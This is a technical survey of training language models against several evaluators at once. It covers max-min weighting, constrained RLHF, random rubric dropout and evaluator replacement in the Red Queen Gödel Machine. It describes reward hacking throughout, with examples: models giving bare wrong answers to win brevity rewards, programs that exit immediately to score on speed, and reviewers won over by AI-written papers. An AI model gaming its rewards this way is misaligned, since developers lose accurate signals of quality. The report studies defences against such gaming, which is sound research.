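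Averaged over a long run, the policies give each kind of answer about half the time, as the max-min solution requires, but each individual policy either always answers in detail or always answers briefly. A developer who deploys the last policy therefore gets a lowest average score of 0.4 if it answers in detail and 0.2 if it answers briefly. Arbital's *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry* describes a similar problem with a classifier that a model is trained to fool. If the classifier learns only from the model's current strategy, the two can cycle indefinitely.

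Ramesh, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Task GRPO*, saw this behavior when they trained language models on several reasoning tasks and shifted weight toward the lowest-scoring task. The weight on the worst task quickly approached one and stayed there until another task became the worst. Countdown, an arithmetic puzzle, got almost no weight after the early steps.

Their remedy also accounts for each task's recent improvement, so a task with low scores gets less extra weight if it is already improving. They also adjusted how prompts are sampled, because prompts whose answers all get the same score contribute nothing to a GRPO update. Accuracy on the worst task was 16 to 28 percentage points higher than with ordinary GRPO, and average accuracy remained competitive.

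These weights applied to tasks instead of evaluators, and a program could check the answers, so a low score meant the model was doing badly. With LLM judges, the same update could concentrate the weight on the harshest judge.

### What the max-min solution guarantees

*A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning* (Syed and Schapire, 2007) gives a guarantee for the average over a run. In apprenticeship learning, a program watches an expert perform a task without knowing what reward the expert's behavior should earn. Syed and Schapire assume that the true reward is a weighted average of k measurable features, with unknown non-negative weights. In their driving simulator, the features were speed, avoiding collisions and staying on the road.

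The program looks for the policy that does best relative to the expert under the least favorable weights:

max over π, min over w, of Σ w_i·(J_i(π) − J_i(expert)).

The value of this game is never negative. By von Neumann's minimax theorem, the value stays the same if the adversary chooses the weights first, and for any fixed weights some policy does at least as well as the expert. The solution therefore matches or beats the expert whatever the true weights are.

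In each round, the algorithm finds the best policy for the current weights, then shifts weight toward the features on which this policy does worst relative to the expert. After the last round, it picks one of these policies at random and follows it throughout. The number of rounds needed for a given accuracy grows in proportion to ln k, where k is the number of features, so a hundred features take only twice as many rounds as ten.

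One simulated expert drove fast and ignored collisions, having 1.1 per second. The algorithm learned to drive equally fast with 0.5 collisions per second. Another expert drove slowly and tried to hit cars and leave the road, and the algorithm learned to drive at medium speed without hitting cars or leaving the road. An earlier method, which tried to match the expert's features, copied both experts' faults.

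Without an expert, J_i(expert) becomes zero, and the problem is the game between the policy and the weights described above. If the target quality is a weighted average of the evaluators' scores, it can't be lower than the lowest average score from any one evaluator. The max-min policy therefore gives the best guarantee available to a developer who knows nothing about the right weights.

That guarantee weakens when the evaluators share an error. Syed and Schapire subtract a term for representation error, the largest gap in any situation between the true reward and the closest weighted average of the features. If all the evaluators share a three-point error on one answer, this gap is at least three points, however rare the answer is.

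More of each feature must also be better when everything else is equal. If the developer is unsure whether this holds for a feature, Syed and Schapire suggest including both the feature and its negative. If every feature is paired with its negative, the value of the game is zero and the algorithm just imitates the expert.

### The worst evaluator on each output and on average

The max-min game looks for the evaluator with the lowest average score, while the minimum rule takes the lowest score on each output. These can favor different policies. Suppose a policy produces two kinds of answer equally often:

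| | Evaluator A | Evaluator B | Lower score |
|---|---|---|---|
| First kind | 9 | 3 | 3 |
| Second kind | 3 | 9 | 3 |
| Average | 6 | 6 | 3 |

The worst average is 6, but the average of the worst scores is 3. The second number can never be higher than the first, because the lowest score for each output is never higher than the score from any one evaluator. A second policy whose answers all get 5 from both evaluators would rank below this one by worst average but above it by the average of the worst scores.

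Which rule is better depends on how the evaluators err. If every answer in the table has a true quality of 3, each evaluator overrates one kind by six points. The average rule then rewards a policy for exploiting the two evaluators' errors in turn, while the per-output rule scores every answer correctly. If the true quality is 9, each evaluator underrates one kind, and the per-output rule underrates the policy by more than the average rule does.

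*Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* (Zhang, Ton and colleagues, 2024) applies average pessimism to a single reward model. The last layer of a reward model multiplies a list of numbers describing the answer by a list of coefficients. The preference data don't determine these coefficients exactly, so many versions of the reward model are plausible. The paper's method, AdvPO, trains the policy against the plausible version that gives the policy's outputs the lowest average reward.

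They prove that penalizing each answer for its own uncertainty is more pessimistic than penalizing uncertainty in the policy's average score. In effect, it allows each answer to be scored by a different version of the reward model. Suppose every plausible version that lowers one answer's score raises another's by the same amount. If a policy gives both answers equally often, its average score is the same in every version, so penalizing uncertainty in the average has no effect, while penalizing each answer still lowers the policy's score.

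Zhang, Ton and colleagues compared AdvPO with a per-answer penalty based on the same uncertainty estimate, using 7-billion-parameter models and a combination of GPT-4 and human judgments. On assistant dialogue, AdvPO's answers won 36.0% of comparisons and lost 24.5%. On summaries of Reddit posts, they won 67% and lost 30%.

But AdvPO also measures each answer's reward relative to a reference answer's, which the per-answer method did not do. On summaries, AdvPO with reference answers won 74% of comparisons against AdvPO without them and lost 17%. Much of its advantage over the per-answer penalty may therefore come from the reference answers rather than from average pessimism.

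### Limiting each evaluator to its useful range

The max-min game uses no evidence about true quality, so it can keep pushing every score up after the scores have stopped tracking quality. *Constrained training* sets a target score for each evaluator and reduces that evaluator's weight once the policy reaches it. Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2023) made an early attempt at this in *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, where they called the score beyond which quality falls the *proxy point*.

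Their policy was GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, which they trained to continue everyday conversations. One evaluator, METEOR, measured how closely a reply's wording matched a human reply. The other checked whether the reply had the same intent as the human one, such as asking a question. They measured true quality as the average of six other automatic metrics, three for overlap with the human reply and three for variety. They chose these metrics so that overoptimization would occur, and did not try to model human preferences.

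They first trained policies on each evaluator alone, without a KL penalty. In both cases, the quality measure rose and then fell. They then fitted a surface that predicted quality from both scores. Its highest point was not at the two proxy points found separately.

A made-up example shows why setting a separate limit for each score can fail. Suppose two scores, A and B, both start at 2, and quality equals (A + B) − (A + B)²/20, which is highest when the scores add up to 10. If the policy trains on A while B stays at 2, quality peaks when A reaches 8, so the limit for A is 8. The limit for B, found the same way, is also 8. But a policy that reaches both limits has a quality of 3.2, the same as when it started, while the best possible quality is 5.

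In their most successful version, Moskovitz and colleagues kept the policy as close as possible to its starting point while requiring each average score J_i to equal its target θ_i. This amounts to maximizing

−KL(π‖π₀) + Σ ξ_i·(J_i(π) − θ_i).

The numbers ξ_i are *Lagrange multipliers*, which act as weights and don't have to sum to one. The basic update is

new ξ_i = ξ_i + η·(θ_i − J_i(π)).

The target for intent is 0.48, so an average score of 0.40 raises its weight and a score of 0.55 lowers it. If the weight becomes negative, training pushes the score back down. A second version kept the weights from going below zero, so an evaluator whose score was over its target stopped affecting training, but the score could still drift higher, as the intent score did.

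The targets use evidence from an anchor to reflect how far each evaluator can be trusted, and the multipliers apply the pressure to meet them. Both versions scored higher on the quality measure than training with the best of ten fixed-weight settings. The version that allowed negative weights also held up better when training continued three times as long. Targets that accounted for the correlation between evaluators worked better than the separate proxy points. When the targets were 10% too low, quality leveled off early, and when they were 10% too high, the policy overoptimized.

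Finding the targets requires measurements of true quality, and the main method needed several training runs to collect them. Moskovitz and colleagues also adjusted the targets during a single run by testing a few pairs of targets and moving toward those with better results. This saved computation, but they warn that the range of achievable targets was so small that some of the initial guesses could have been good by chance.

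A target also limits only an average score. Two policies can both average 0.48 for intent while one writes good replies and the other exploits the evaluator. A target that worked in one run may therefore fail in a later run if the policy reaches it in a different way.

### Getting the last policy to settle

Constrained training is also a game between a policy and weights, so it can cycle. In an appendix, Moskovitz and colleagues show a run in which the multipliers swung widely throughout training, using one of their less successful versions. The standard theory guarantees only that the average over the run approaches the solution, but developers normally deploy the last policy.

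Li, Ju and Shroff (2026), in *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual*, explain the problem with a simple type of game. In its smallest version, the policy is one number x, the weight is one number y, the policy tries to raise x·y and the weight tries to lower it. The solution is x = y = 0. With step size α, the usual updates are

new x = x + αy, and new y = y − αx.

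Squaring and adding gives (new x)² + (new y)² = (1 + α²)(x² + y²). The pair circles the solution and moves a little farther away at every step, although its average position can still approach zero.

The remedy is an *optimistic* update, which replaces the current gradient with twice the current gradient minus the previous one. Each side then responds to an estimate of where the other is heading instead of only to where it is now. With α = 0.1, the squared distance from the solution grows by 1% per step under the usual updates, but after the first few steps it shrinks by about 1% per step under optimistic ones.

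Li, Ju and Shroff prove that with optimistic updates the last policy approaches the solution at a steady rate, if the algorithm can adjust the probability of every answer directly and some policy meets all the constraints with a margin. For neural networks, they prove under further assumptions that the last policy gets within some distance of the solution, which depends on the errors in each update.

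They then trained a 7-billion-parameter model to be helpful while meeting a safety constraint, deliberately using large step sizes, which make the usual method unstable. The optimistic method met the constraint with competitive helpfulness scores, while the usual method ended with worse safety scores. The final evaluation used the same helpfulness and safety models as the training, so it tests whether training was stable but not whether the policy had exploited those models.

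### When one evaluator is easier to satisfy

Training on a mixture can make a model worse even when every evaluator is accurate. In *Multi-Reward Hacking*, Li, Woo and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen and Llama models on mathematics and programming with one reward for correctness and another for something easier to achieve, such as brevity. One model found a remainder correctly in 205 tokens when trained on correctness alone, but gave a bare, wrong answer in 8 tokens when trained on the sum of correctness and brevity. In programming, a reward for speed led to programs that exited immediately without solving the problem.

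Training favors the easy reward because the policy can get it more reliably. Suppose no answer can be both short and correct. A short guess always earns the brevity reward, while working through the problem earns the correctness reward with probability ρ. At equal weights, guessing earns 1 and working earns ρ on average, so guessing earns more unless the model is always right. Li, Woo and colleagues prove that in a simple model of this kind, GRPO's average update leads the policy to the easy behavior even if it starts out favoring the hard one.

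If brevity counts w times as much as correctness, guessing earns a reward of w, so w must be below the success rate ρ. That rate varies between problems and models, which may explain why a weight that was safe for one model size failed for another. In the experiments, lowering the weight on brevity delayed the collapse without preventing it. Constrained training and rescaling each reward separately also lost correctness in most settings.

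Their own method, Trust-Anchored Gating (TAG), gives credit for brevity only when the answer is correct. A simple rule of this kind is correctness × (1 + λ·brevity), where both rewards are 0 or 1. On a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model, at least one of four sampled answers was correct 58.1% of the time with TAG and 22.0% with the plain sum. Responses were also 44% shorter with TAG than with training on correctness alone.

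TAG decides which evaluator the others should depend on by training briefly on each one alone and picking the one that changes the policy least, on the assumption that evaluators that are easy to exploit will change it a lot. This method estimates how far to trust each evaluator without labels, and it picked correctness in every setting tested. But an evaluator that gives every answer the same score wouldn't change the policy at all, so a small change can also mean that an evaluator is useless.

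### Weights that follow learning progress

Lu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting*, change the weights in the reward during training according to how well the policy is learning. They trained models to solve mathematics problems accurately, concisely and clearly, and used simple rules to score each answer 0 or 1 on each of these aims. They studied how to balance several aims, and didn't test whether changing the weights prevents a policy from exploiting evaluators' mistakes.

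Their first method compares checkpoints, which are saved versions of the model. One checkpoint beats another if it does at least as well on every aim and better on at least one. The *Pareto front* is the set of checkpoints that no other checkpoint beats. The *hypervolume* is the size of the region of scores that the front matches or exceeds. With two aims and checkpoints at (0.8, 0.5) and (0.6, 0.7), the hypervolume is an area of 0.52. Adding a checkpoint at (0.7, 0.7) raises it to 0.54.

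After each step, the method multiplies the next rewards by

0.5 + 1.5·tanh(increase in hypervolume).

An increase of 0.02 gives a factor of 0.53, and no increase gives 0.5. The factor multiplies the whole weighted reward, so the relative weights of the three aims stay fixed. In standard GRPO, the factor should have no effect, because dividing by each group's standard deviation cancels it.

Lu and colleagues compared the method against fixed weights on an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model, using three reinforcement-learning algorithms and three choices of weights. The method did better on all three aims in four of the nine comparisons. On average, it didn't reduce the number of training steps needed to reach the front.

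The second method does change the relative weights. For each aim i, it computes the gradient g_i, the direction in which changing the model's parameters most increases that aim's score. It then updates the weights by

new w_i proportional to w_i·exp(c·I_i), where I_i = g_i · (g₁ + … + g_K)

and c sets the size of the update. An aim gains weight relative to the others if it still has a large gradient of its own or if improving it also improves other aims.

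The table compares the second method with the best result on each measure from three fixed settings. The numbers are averages over the checkpoints on each front.

| Training algorithm | Weights | Accuracy | Tokens per answer | Clarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | Best fixed | 0.836 | 831 | 0.960 |
| GRPO | Gradient-based | 0.836 | 650 | 0.980 |
| REINFORCE | Best fixed | 0.764 | 1,336 | 0.850 |
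| REINFORCE | Gradient-based | 0.802 | 1,202 | 0.868 |
| RLOO | Best fixed | 0.830 | 824 | 0.940 |
| RLOO | Gradient-based | 0.820 | 701 | 0.980 |

The gradient-based method also reached its front in 6.1 fewer steps on average, or about 9% fewer. The weight on conciseness fell to about 0.2, and most of the weight it lost went to accuracy, which took longer to learn. Gains were limited for two other models, whose shorter answers were consistently less accurate.

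Other training settings mattered at least as much as the weights. In the hypervolume experiment, which used a constant learning rate, GRPO with fixed weights favoring conciseness and clarity produced answers of 650 tokens with an accuracy of 0.837 and a clarity of 0.970, almost the same as the gradient-based result. Under REINFORCE, fixed weights in that experiment gave answers of 676 to 872 tokens with a clarity of at least 0.977, both far better than the gradient-based method's 1,202 tokens and 0.868.

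Shifting weight away from conciseness once it was easy to satisfy may reduce the risk that Li, Woo and colleagues describe. But the gradient rule could make gaming worse. Suppose two evaluators that favor long answers each have the gradient (2, 0), and a third that measures quality has the gradient (0, 1). The gradients sum to (4, 1), so I_i is 8 for each biased evaluator and 1 for the accurate one. With equal starting weights and c = 0.1, one update cuts the accurate evaluator's weight from 0.33 to 0.20. The biased evaluators gain weight because their shared error is easy to exploit and their gradients reinforce each other.

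*DVAO* (2026) gives more weight to rewards that vary more among the answers to a prompt, because it treats higher variance as a stronger learning signal. But noise also raises variance, so this rule can give a noisy evaluator more weight than an accurate one.

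## Drawing the weights at random

A developer could pick one evaluator at random for each batch of answers, or keep changing the weights unpredictably, but unpredictability alone makes no difference to a policy trained to maximize its expected score. The hope is that a policy can't game a score it can't predict. Jeremy Bentham applied the same idea to civil service exams in 1830, arguing that their content should be kept uncertain so that candidates would study everything.

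### Why a lottery equals an average

Suppose the policy writes answer y and the developer then draws evaluator i with probability w_i. The expected score is

Σ w_i·r_i(y),

which is the weighted average. In the earlier example of five answers, the long, bad answer E gets 10 from the evaluator that favors length and 2 from the other. A coin flip between them gives E an average of 6 and the best answer, B, an average of 8, exactly as the equally weighted mixture does. Keeping the weights secret doesn't help either, because the policy never reads them. It learns from rewards, which reflect the average weights over many steps.

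The same holds for training updates. In *Reasonable Effectiveness of Random Weighting*, Lin, Ye and colleagues (2021) trained models on several tasks at once and drew new task weights at every step. On average, the resulting gradient equals the gradient for fixed weights, so the random draws add only noise. Random weights still did better than equal ones in their experiments. They argue that the noise helps training escape solutions that work only for very precise parameter values. However, their models learned from labeled data, not from evaluators that a policy could exploit.

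Even a random draw among complicated rules gives the same expected reward as some fixed rule. Suppose an answer earns a point only if it meets all three criteria drawn at random from a list of ten. An answer that meets five of the ten earns the point 8% of the time, and one that meets nine earns it 70% of the time. Awarding 0.08 and 0.70 points directly would give the policy the same expected reward. The random draw therefore creates no incentive that a fixed rule couldn't, though it may take less work because the developer checks only three criteria.

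The requirement to meet all three criteria is what changes the incentive in this example. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) tests a similar requirement without a lottery. Training a 4-billion-parameter model on an ordinary weighted medical rubric cut its score on separate criteria written by physicians from 54.1 to 26.0. Grouping the rubric's criteria, so that a group counted only if the answer met every criterion in it, recovered about a third of the loss.

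### Where the equivalence fails

The equivalence fails under best-of-n if the developer draws the evaluator before choosing an answer. With all five answers in the pool, the equal mixture always picks B, which has a quality of 8. The evaluator that favors length picks E, which has a quality of 2, and the other ties A and B for first, with an average quality of 7. Drawing one evaluator at random therefore gives an average quality of 4.5. The errors don't offset each other because each choice depends on only one evaluator.

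If a developer draws one evaluator for a whole group of answers and standardizes its scores, the average result over many draws is the sum of separately standardized rewards that *GDPO* uses. GRPO instead standardizes the total reward.

Suppose evaluator A gives two answers 10 and 0, and evaluator B gives them 0 and 1. Averaging the evaluators' scores gives the first answer 5 and the second 0.5, which GRPO standardizes to +1 and −1. If the developer instead draws one evaluator at random, the first answer gets +1 under A and −1 under B, which averages to zero. Drawing one evaluator at a time removes the difference in scale, so B has as much influence as A.

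With yes-or-no rewards, standardizing also changes the objective. *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?* (Davis and Recht, 2025) shows that GRPO approximately maximizes arcsin(√p) instead of p, the share of answers to a prompt that pass. Raising p by one percentage point therefore counts about five times as much near 1% or 99% as near 50%.

Standardizing can favor or discourage balance between evaluators. With two equally likely evaluators, pass rates of 30% and 30% count for more than 10% and 50%, but 70% and 70% count for less than 90% and 50%. Standardizing therefore doesn't reliably make a policy satisfy every evaluator.

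### An employee who knows which task is easier

Risk aversion is the exception that economists have studied most. Ederer, Holden and Meyer (2018), in *Gaming and strategic opacity in incentive provision*, model an employee with two tasks, one of which takes more effort. The employee knows which task is easier, but the employer doesn't. With effort e on the easier task and e′ on the harder one, the employee's cost is

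½(e + λe′)², where λ > 1.

The employer wants both tasks done and can measure output on each, with some noise. The employer's benefit is (δ × smaller effort + larger effort)/(δ + 1), so balance matters a lot when δ is large.

If the employer pays the same fixed rate for both tasks, the employee does only the easier one. Paying more for the harder task would solve this if the employer knew which task that was. Offering a choice of contracts doesn't work, because a contract that pays extra for one employee's harder task is even more attractive to an employee who finds that task easy.

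The employer can instead announce that a coin flip, made after the work is done, will decide which task pays β per unit of output and which pays only kβ, where k is less than 1. An employee who did only one task might then be paid mainly for the other. If the employee works on both tasks, the difference in effort is

e − e′ = ln[(λ − k)/(1 − kλ)] / [rβ(1 − k)],

where r measures risk aversion. The table uses λ = 1.2, β = 1 and k = 0, so only the drawn task pays.

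| Risk aversion r | Effort on the easier task | Effort on the harder task |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.31 | 0.12 |
| 4 | 0.23 | 0.19 |
| 20 | 0.21 | 0.20 |

At these settings, an employee with r below about 0.4 ignores the harder task. Standard reinforcement learning maximizes expected reward, which corresponds to the first row.

Opacity has a cost, because the employer must pay the employee more to accept the risk. Ederer and colleagues prove that a transparent contract is better if any of these conditions holds:

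- The employer knows which task is easier.
- The tasks are equally costly to the employee, and the measurement errors are not perfectly correlated.
- The employee is not risk-averse enough to work on both tasks under the lottery.
- Balance matters too little to the employer (δ ≤ λ).

When balance matters enough, opacity is the better choice in three limiting cases: the tasks differ only slightly in difficulty, the employee is very risk-averse and measurement is precise, or the measurement errors are small or highly correlated. In the last case, the employer loses little by basing pay mostly on one measure, because adding a second would average out little of the noise.

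The employee's risk aversion has the same form as a rule from earlier in the report. Leaving measurement noise aside, the employee values an even chance of payments P₁ and P₂ at

−(1/r)·log[(e^(−rP₁) + e^(−rP₂))/2],

which is the soft minimum with temperature 1/r. A developer can train on the soft minimum directly and get the effect of risk aversion without a lottery. *RVPO* (2026) also builds risk sensitivity into the training objective, by penalizing variance, because an average lets a high score on one reward make up for a low score on another.

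Ederer and colleagues note that some fixed, nonlinear contract could always replace the coin flip at a lower cost to the employer. They set such contracts aside as too complicated to describe and understand, which is a good reason with employees but a weaker one with a training algorithm. They also find that letting the employer choose between the two pay rules after seeing the results works at least as well as the coin flip. The employer would then pay the lower of the two amounts, which is the minimum rule.

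### Rubric Dropout

Ederer and colleagues extend their model to many tasks, with the employer rewarding a random subset of them. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang and colleagues similarly remove a random fraction f of a rubric's criteria, always keeping at least three, and score each answer by the usual weighted share of the remaining criteria that it meets. The same criteria apply to all 16 answers to a prompt, so their scores remain comparable, and the selection changes at every training step. The judge still grades the full rubric in one call, so dropout requires no extra judging.

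They trained Qwen3 models of three sizes on medical rubrics, which averaged about 30 criteria, and science rubrics, which averaged about 27. GPT-4o-mini was the training judge, and the stronger judge was Claude Sonnet 4.6, which costs twenty times as much. The table gives benchmark scores averaged over steps 400 to 600. The gap is the training judge's score minus the stronger judge's, in percentage points.

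| Model and subject | Stronger judge: full rubric | 30% dropped | 50% dropped | Gap: full rubric | 30% dropped | 50% dropped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, medical | 28.2 | 29.2 | 30.1 | 40.3 | 38.7 | 38.4 |
| 4B, medical | 23.2 | 23.9 | 26.2 | 46.9 | 43.2 | 44.4 |
| 1.7B, medical | 16.3 | 18.0 | 16.3 | 50.0 | 50.7 | 52.5 |
| 8B, science | 50.4 | 56.8 | 57.4 | 37.2 | 29.9 | 29.5 |
| 4B, science | 41.6 | 47.0 | 43.7 | 46.6 | 40.1 | 43.2 |
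| 1.7B, science | 34.4 | 36.8 | 37.8 | 48.1 | 45.2 | 43.9 |

Training reward on the full rubric was never more than 0.6 points lower with dropout than without it, and in four of the six science runs it was higher. But the training judge also assigned this reward, so it shows only that the policies still scored well with that judge.

Dropout hardly changed each model's best score, but it reduced the decline that followed. On science questions, the largest model lost about 22 points without dropout, 18.0 with 30% of criteria dropped, and 16.4 with 50% dropped. At best, dropout prevented about a quarter of the decline. Its advantage persisted when Yang and colleagues extended the full-rubric and 50% runs to two passes through the data.

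Nearly all the results come from single runs. In the one repeat, Yang and colleagues reran the 4-billion-parameter medical model with 50% dropout, and its score fell from 26.2 to 23.1, about the same as with the full rubric. The 3.1-point difference between the two runs, which used the same settings, is larger than any of the medical gains in the table. The science gains of 6.4 and 7.0 points for the largest model are more convincing.

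Some support comes from *Intra-Rubric Reward Divergence* (2026), which used Rubric Dropout as a baseline for another method. On a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, dropping 30% of criteria raised scores on four benchmarks by between 1.27 and 3.23 points. The largest gain, which amounts to only about six questions, was on GPQA Diamond, a set of multiple-choice science questions that can be graded without a judge's opinion.

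The amount and pattern of dropout may matter too. In the medical runs with the largest model, dropping 20% to 50% of the criteria gave scores 0.4 to 2.0 points higher than the full rubric, while dropping 60% gave a score 0.5 points lower. Weighting each criterion by how much its verdicts varied gave a score 1.2 points lower than the full rubric.

Yang and colleagues also tried dropping similar criteria together. If three criteria repeat one requirement, dropping each independently half the time removes the requirement an eighth of the time, while dropping them as a block removes it half the time. Block dropout scored 0.8 to 2.8 points higher than ordinary dropout across the six settings. But the 2.8-point gain comes from the later of two pairs of runs, and block dropout scored 1.1 points lower in the earlier pair.

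### Why dropout might help anyway

Yang and colleagues argue that a shortcut satisfying one criterion earns a reward only when that criterion is in use, so training never reinforces it reliably. An unreliable reward would deter a risk-averse employee, but unreliability alone doesn't reduce the expected reward that a policy maximizes. Genuine improvements also earn a reward only when the relevant criteria are in use.

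Their own appendix shows this. Let w_k be the weight of criterion k, and let δ_k be an answer's verdict on it (1 if met, 0 if not) minus the group's average. Before standardizing, the answer's lead over its group under dropout has

- mean (1 − f) × its lead on the full rubric,
- variance f(1 − f) × Σ (w_k·δ_k)².

Every answer's expected lead shrinks by the same factor, but some leads vary more than others. Suppose one answer leads by five points on a single criterion, and another leads by one point on each of five criteria. If each criterion is independently dropped with probability one half, both lead by 2.5 points on average, but the standard deviation is 2.5 for the first and 1.1 for the second.

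Yang and colleagues suggest that this extra noise slows the learning of tricks that depend on one criterion, though they call this an intuition, not an established mechanism. Noise that averages to zero doesn't change the average direction of the updates, but it could still slow some kinds of learning if the optimizer takes smaller steps where gradients are noisy.

Standardizing within each group is another possible explanation. When dropout removes the criteria that put a formulaic answer ahead, GRPO scales up whatever differences remain to the usual size. Some updates then depend on criteria that the rest of the rubric would have outweighed. This changes the average update as well as the noise, and it helps if those criteria measure real quality. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their formulas leave out standardization, but they didn't test dropout without it.

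Dropout might also only slow training, so that the same decline comes later. To check, they compared runs at points where the training judge was wrongly accepting the same share of criteria, according to the stronger judge. When that share was 40% on medical questions, the stronger judge gave scores of 31.3% with half the criteria dropped and 28.5% with the full rubric. When it was 35% on science questions, the scores were 52.5% and 50.8%. These differences suggest that dropout does more than delay the decline, but the evidence is weak because each condition had only one run.

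### Faults in every draw

Randomly selecting criteria doesn't help with a fault that no criterion penalizes. One answer described in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* didn't advise calling emergency services until after 2,165 characters, and nothing in the training rubric penalized putting the advice so late. Adding an unnecessary high-risk test to answers didn't lower their reward either. As *RubricArmor* (2026) points out, defenses that act during training, including Rubric Dropout, leave such defects in the rubric.

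A judge that grades every criterion can also bring the same bias to every draw. For the largest model under the full rubric, GPT-4o-mini accepted 40.4% of the medical criteria that the stronger judge rejected. With half the criteria dropped, it still accepted 37.2%. *AgentTune* (2026), a training system for AI agents, varies the judge's prompt at random so that a policy can't adapt to one wording. That may average out errors caused by particular wordings, but if the same model reads all the prompts, any bias it shows under every wording will remain.

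## Replacing evaluators and checking the mixture from outside

Changing the weights can't help once the policy has found a bad answer that every current evaluator scores above a good one. The bad answer wins under any non-negative weights, whether the developer fixes them, learns them or draws them at random. The developer then needs an evaluator that ranks the two answers correctly, and can either add it to the mixture or use it to replace an evaluator that no longer works.

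### Adding an evaluator or swapping one out

Adding one good evaluator to a mixture may not be enough to make the better answer win. Suppose four equally weighted evaluators each score a bad answer two points above a good one, and a new evaluator scores the good answer three points higher. With all five at equal weights, the bad answer still leads by (4 × 2 − 3)/5 = 1 point. If the new evaluator replaces one of the four, the lead is (3 × 2 − 3)/4 = 0.75 points. The good answer wins only when the new evaluator has more than 40% of the weight. An algorithm that sets weights by past accuracy has no basis for giving a new evaluator that much weight unless the developer first tests the evaluator on old outputs of known quality.

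Old evaluators may still catch faults that the new one misses. If they are removed, the policy can return to exploits that they used to penalize. In the experiments by Wolf and colleagues, keeping older reward models alongside the newest one helped, though only at the larger model size. However, each evaluator has to score every new output, so a mixture that only grows needs more compute as evaluators are added.

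### The Red Queen Gödel Machine

*The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that replaces its evaluators on a schedule. A Gödel machine is a theoretical program that rewrites its own code whenever it can prove that the change is beneficial. The Red Queen hypothesis in biology is the idea that species must keep adapting because their competitors do.

In this system, a language model edits the code of AI agents, and an archive keeps the resulting versions. Some agents do a task, such as writing papers, and others grade the results. The search proceeds in periods:

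1. During a period, one frozen evaluator grades all the work, so scores from that period are comparable.
2. Meanwhile, the search develops new evaluators and tests them on held-out cases with known answers. For paper reviewing, these are 100 papers, half of them accepted and half rejected in the original decisions.
3. At the end of the period, the challenger with the best record on these cases replaces the frozen evaluator if its record is better.
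4. After a swap, the system erases every score that depended on the old evaluator. It keeps the agents and their outputs, and the new evaluator rescores old outputs only when the search returns to them.

Some evaluators have been tested on more cases than others, so the system compares cautious estimates of their accuracy. Each estimate is the 5th percentile of a Beta(1 + correct, 1 + wrong) distribution, which describes the plausible values of a success rate. An evaluator that got 80 of 100 cases right has an estimate of about 0.72. A challenger that got 9 of 10 right would not replace it, because the challenger's estimate is 0.64.

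Choosing the best of many challengers is still a form of best-of-n, so luck can affect the result. Iacob and colleagues show that if each measured score is within η of the exact score on the labeled set, a swap can lower the exact score by at most 2η. The labeled set is also a sample, so an accuracy of 80% measured on 100 labels has a standard error of four percentage points.

They ran the search with parts removed to see what each part contributed. When one reviewer graded papers for the whole run, it eventually accepted all 75 of the writer's validation papers, while its accuracy on labeled human papers was 78%. With swapping, reviewer accuracy was between 91% and 95%, but these figures come from few papers and are probably too high, because the search used the same labels to choose the reviewers. The final reviewers still accepted about 90% of the writers' papers. When the system kept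 old scores after a swap, outdated evidence piled up, the search kept returning to the same agents, and swaps eventually stopped.

In the coding experiments, the search kept using executable tests and added a code reviewer that it could replace. The best coder passed 23 of 28 held-out tasks (82.1%) on one benchmark, compared with 21 (75.0%) for a baseline search without the evolving reviewer. On a larger benchmark, it passed 119 of 166 tasks, compared with 116. For grading mathematical proofs, the full method agreed with human grades 67.3% of the time, compared with 65.7% for a control whose search evaluator never changed, with intervals of about ten points either way. None of these differences is large enough to show that replacing evaluators helped.

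### Reviewers that favored AI papers

An evaluator can do well on held-out labels and still make the mistakes that matter most in training. In the paper experiments, the most accurate reviewer came from a baseline search that never changed its evaluator. That reviewer accepted AI-written papers at 1.42 to 1.91 times the rate of human-written ones. Its test labels came only from human-written papers, so they couldn't reveal this leniency.

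Iacob and colleagues changed the objective in their own search to correct such errors. After a swap, they collected the AI papers that the outgoing reviewer had accepted. They then rewarded new reviewers for rejecting those papers as well as for matching the decisions on human papers. The table compares the baseline's reviewer with the one that this objective produced.

| | Baseline's reviewer | Reviewer from the changed objective |
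|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on human papers | 88% | 80% |
| Human papers accepted | 45% | 32% |
| Baseline writer's papers accepted | 64% | 10% |
| Papers accepted from two co-evolved writers | 81% and 86% | 29% and 31% |

The new reviewer accepted the co-evolved writers' papers at about the same rate as human-written ones. Its instructions, which the search had produced, required evidence for a paper's claims and included the line "Do not be swayed by fluent writing alone."

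But equal acceptance rates are fair only if the papers are equally good, and no human judged the AI papers. The changed objective treats every AI paper that the old reviewer accepted as a mistake, so a reviewer can score well by being harsh on anything that looks machine-written. The new reviewer accepted only 10% of the baseline writer's papers, less than a third of its rate for human papers. The collection also holds only papers that the most recently replaced reviewer accepted, so a trick that worked on an earlier reviewer could work again.

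A panel of four reviewers accepted 38.8% and 40.5% of the co-evolved writers' papers, compared with 21.8% of the baseline writer's. Two of the four reviewers came from outside these searches. One of these two accepted 43% and 40% of the co-evolved writers' papers and 12% of the baseline writer's, while the other accepted at most 5% of any writer's papers.

### Reusing old scores

A developer who stores each evaluator's score separately can recompute every old total under new weights with simple arithmetic. If the developer keeps only the totals, the evaluators have to score everything again. Replacing one evaluator in a mixture of five makes only that evaluator's scores obsolete. The new evaluator must score the old outputs on the same scale as the others.

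Recomputing the scores doesn't undo selection made under the old weights. In the earlier example of five answers, if the evaluator that favors length starts with 90% of the weight, the long, bad answer E gets 9.2 and the best answer, B, gets 8.8. A developer who keeps only the winner and later switches to equal weights will see E's score fall to 6. B would now win with 8, but the developer has already discarded it.

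In reinforcement learning, training with the old weights has also changed the policy, which now writes more answers like E. New weights affect only what the policy learns from then on. Similarly, the Red Queen Gödel Machine erases an old evaluator's scores but keeps the agents those scores favored, and later agents build on them.

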